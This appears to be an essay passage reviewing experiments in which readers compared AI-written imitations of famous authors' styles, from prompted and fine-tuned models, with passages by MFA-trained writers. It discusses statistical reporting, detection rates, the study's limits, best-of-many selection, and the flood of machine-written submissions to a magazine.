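Experiments can control conditions that are uncertain in prize competitions. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with 28 writers, nearly all of them studying for or holding a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree in creative writing. Models and writers had the same task. They had to write a passage in a well-known author's style, using a detailed summary of the author's original passage, a description of the style and 20 other passages by the author. The results were at most 450 words long. Three writers imitated each of the 50 authors, for $75 a passage and with no time limit.

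In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same instructions as the writers. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to recreate the passage from its summary. They excluded the passage that the writers had to imitate from the training data.

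Readers then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. Three of the MFA-trained writers and about 20 college-educated members of the public judged each pair, and no writer judged a pair that included their own work. Readers chose the better-written passage in some comparisons and the one closer to the author's style in others. The table shows how often they chose the machine's passage.

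| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Quality | 27% | 58% |
| MFA-trained | Style | 29% | 74% |
| General public | Quality | 57% | 70% |
| General public | Style | 51% | 80% |

The paper reports its results mainly as odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger. In the table, experts judging quality chose the prompted models' writing over human writing 27% of the time. The paper gives this as an odds ratio of 0.13, which could be misread as an eightfold preference for human writing. The ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, because it divides the odds of choosing the machine by the odds of choosing the human. The experts' later preference for the fine-tuned models is modest, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 63%.

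*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports more striking figures for quality. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the machine's in 62% afterwards. These figures count the majority verdict of three readers for each pair, which exaggerates a moderate preference. The paper covers the same writers and the same task, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

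Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing the habits that made the models' writing recognizable. Pangram, a program that detects machine writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the more machine-like Pangram rated a passage, the less likely the experts were to choose it, partly because such passages had more clichés. This effect largely disappeared after fine-tuning.

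The experiment tested a narrow part of writing fiction. The instructions supplied the events, so nobody had to invent a plot, and 450 words are too few to show whether a story holds together. The human writers were imitating someone else's voice, and the readers never compared the machine's passage with the original author's, which they might have recognised. The researchers asked readers to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness when judging quality, which may favour smooth prose. The fine-tuned result also rests on only 30 machine passages, one for each author, though readers preferred 28 of them on quality in most comparisons.

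Other evidence is mixed. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2026 New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages, but 54% is close to even, and people who take a newspaper quiz are not a random sample. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding machine literature "both shallow and narrow". One study it cites found that models' stories passed a tenth to a third as many tests of creativity as stories by successful professionals. This result fits the experts' low opinion of the prompted models.

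Blind tests can't show how readers would respond if they knew the author was a machine. In *Know Your Author* (2026), about 250 people rated one of two short stories, which carried a human label, an AI label or no label. Ratings averaged 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with none, differences small enough to be due to chance. Experts may care more about whether the author is a machine. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 of the writers that they had preferred machine passages, some began to question their standards for good writing, and many lost confidence that they could recognise the best machine prose.

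### A better writer or more drafts

The experts changed their minds because fine-tuning made the model write better, not because anyone picked the best of many samples. Each fine-tuned model supplied one passage per author. The researchers drew another only if the passage copied the author's text or left out some of the required content, and GPT-4o then corrected grammar and awkward phrases. For a typical author, training the model and generating 100,000 words cost $81.

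Search might have achieved something similar. Suppose human and machine passages vary equally in quality and readers judge them consistently. Under the bell-curve model, the machine's passages would then have to improve by about 1.2 standard deviations to raise their share of the experts' choices from 27% to 58%. A perfect judge could get that improvement by choosing the best of five prompted drafts. A judge with 66% accuracy, like the one in the paragraph-editing experiment, would need about 80 drafts. Both numbers would be higher if readers were inconsistent, or if one model's drafts for the same request were more alike than the calculation assumes. An editor could read 80 passages of 450 words in under two and a half hours, so for short texts human selection is a practical alternative to a better model.

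Having people choose among machine-written stories stops being practical when the number of drafts grows faster than the number of readers. Neil Clarke, who edits the American science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, received 51 machine-written stories in December 2022, 116 in January and 512 in the first 20 days of February, according to Asia Business Daily. He stopped accepting submissions. The machine-written stories were usually easy to recognise because they were worse, but Clarke feared that there would be so many of them that good work by new human writers would be overlooked.

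A better generator would make this harder, because an editor could no longer reject most of the drafts after a few lines. Reading 50 drafts of only 450 words each takes about an hour and a half. Brown and colleagues had Lean check 10,000 attempts for each theorem, and reading that many drafts would take 288 hours.
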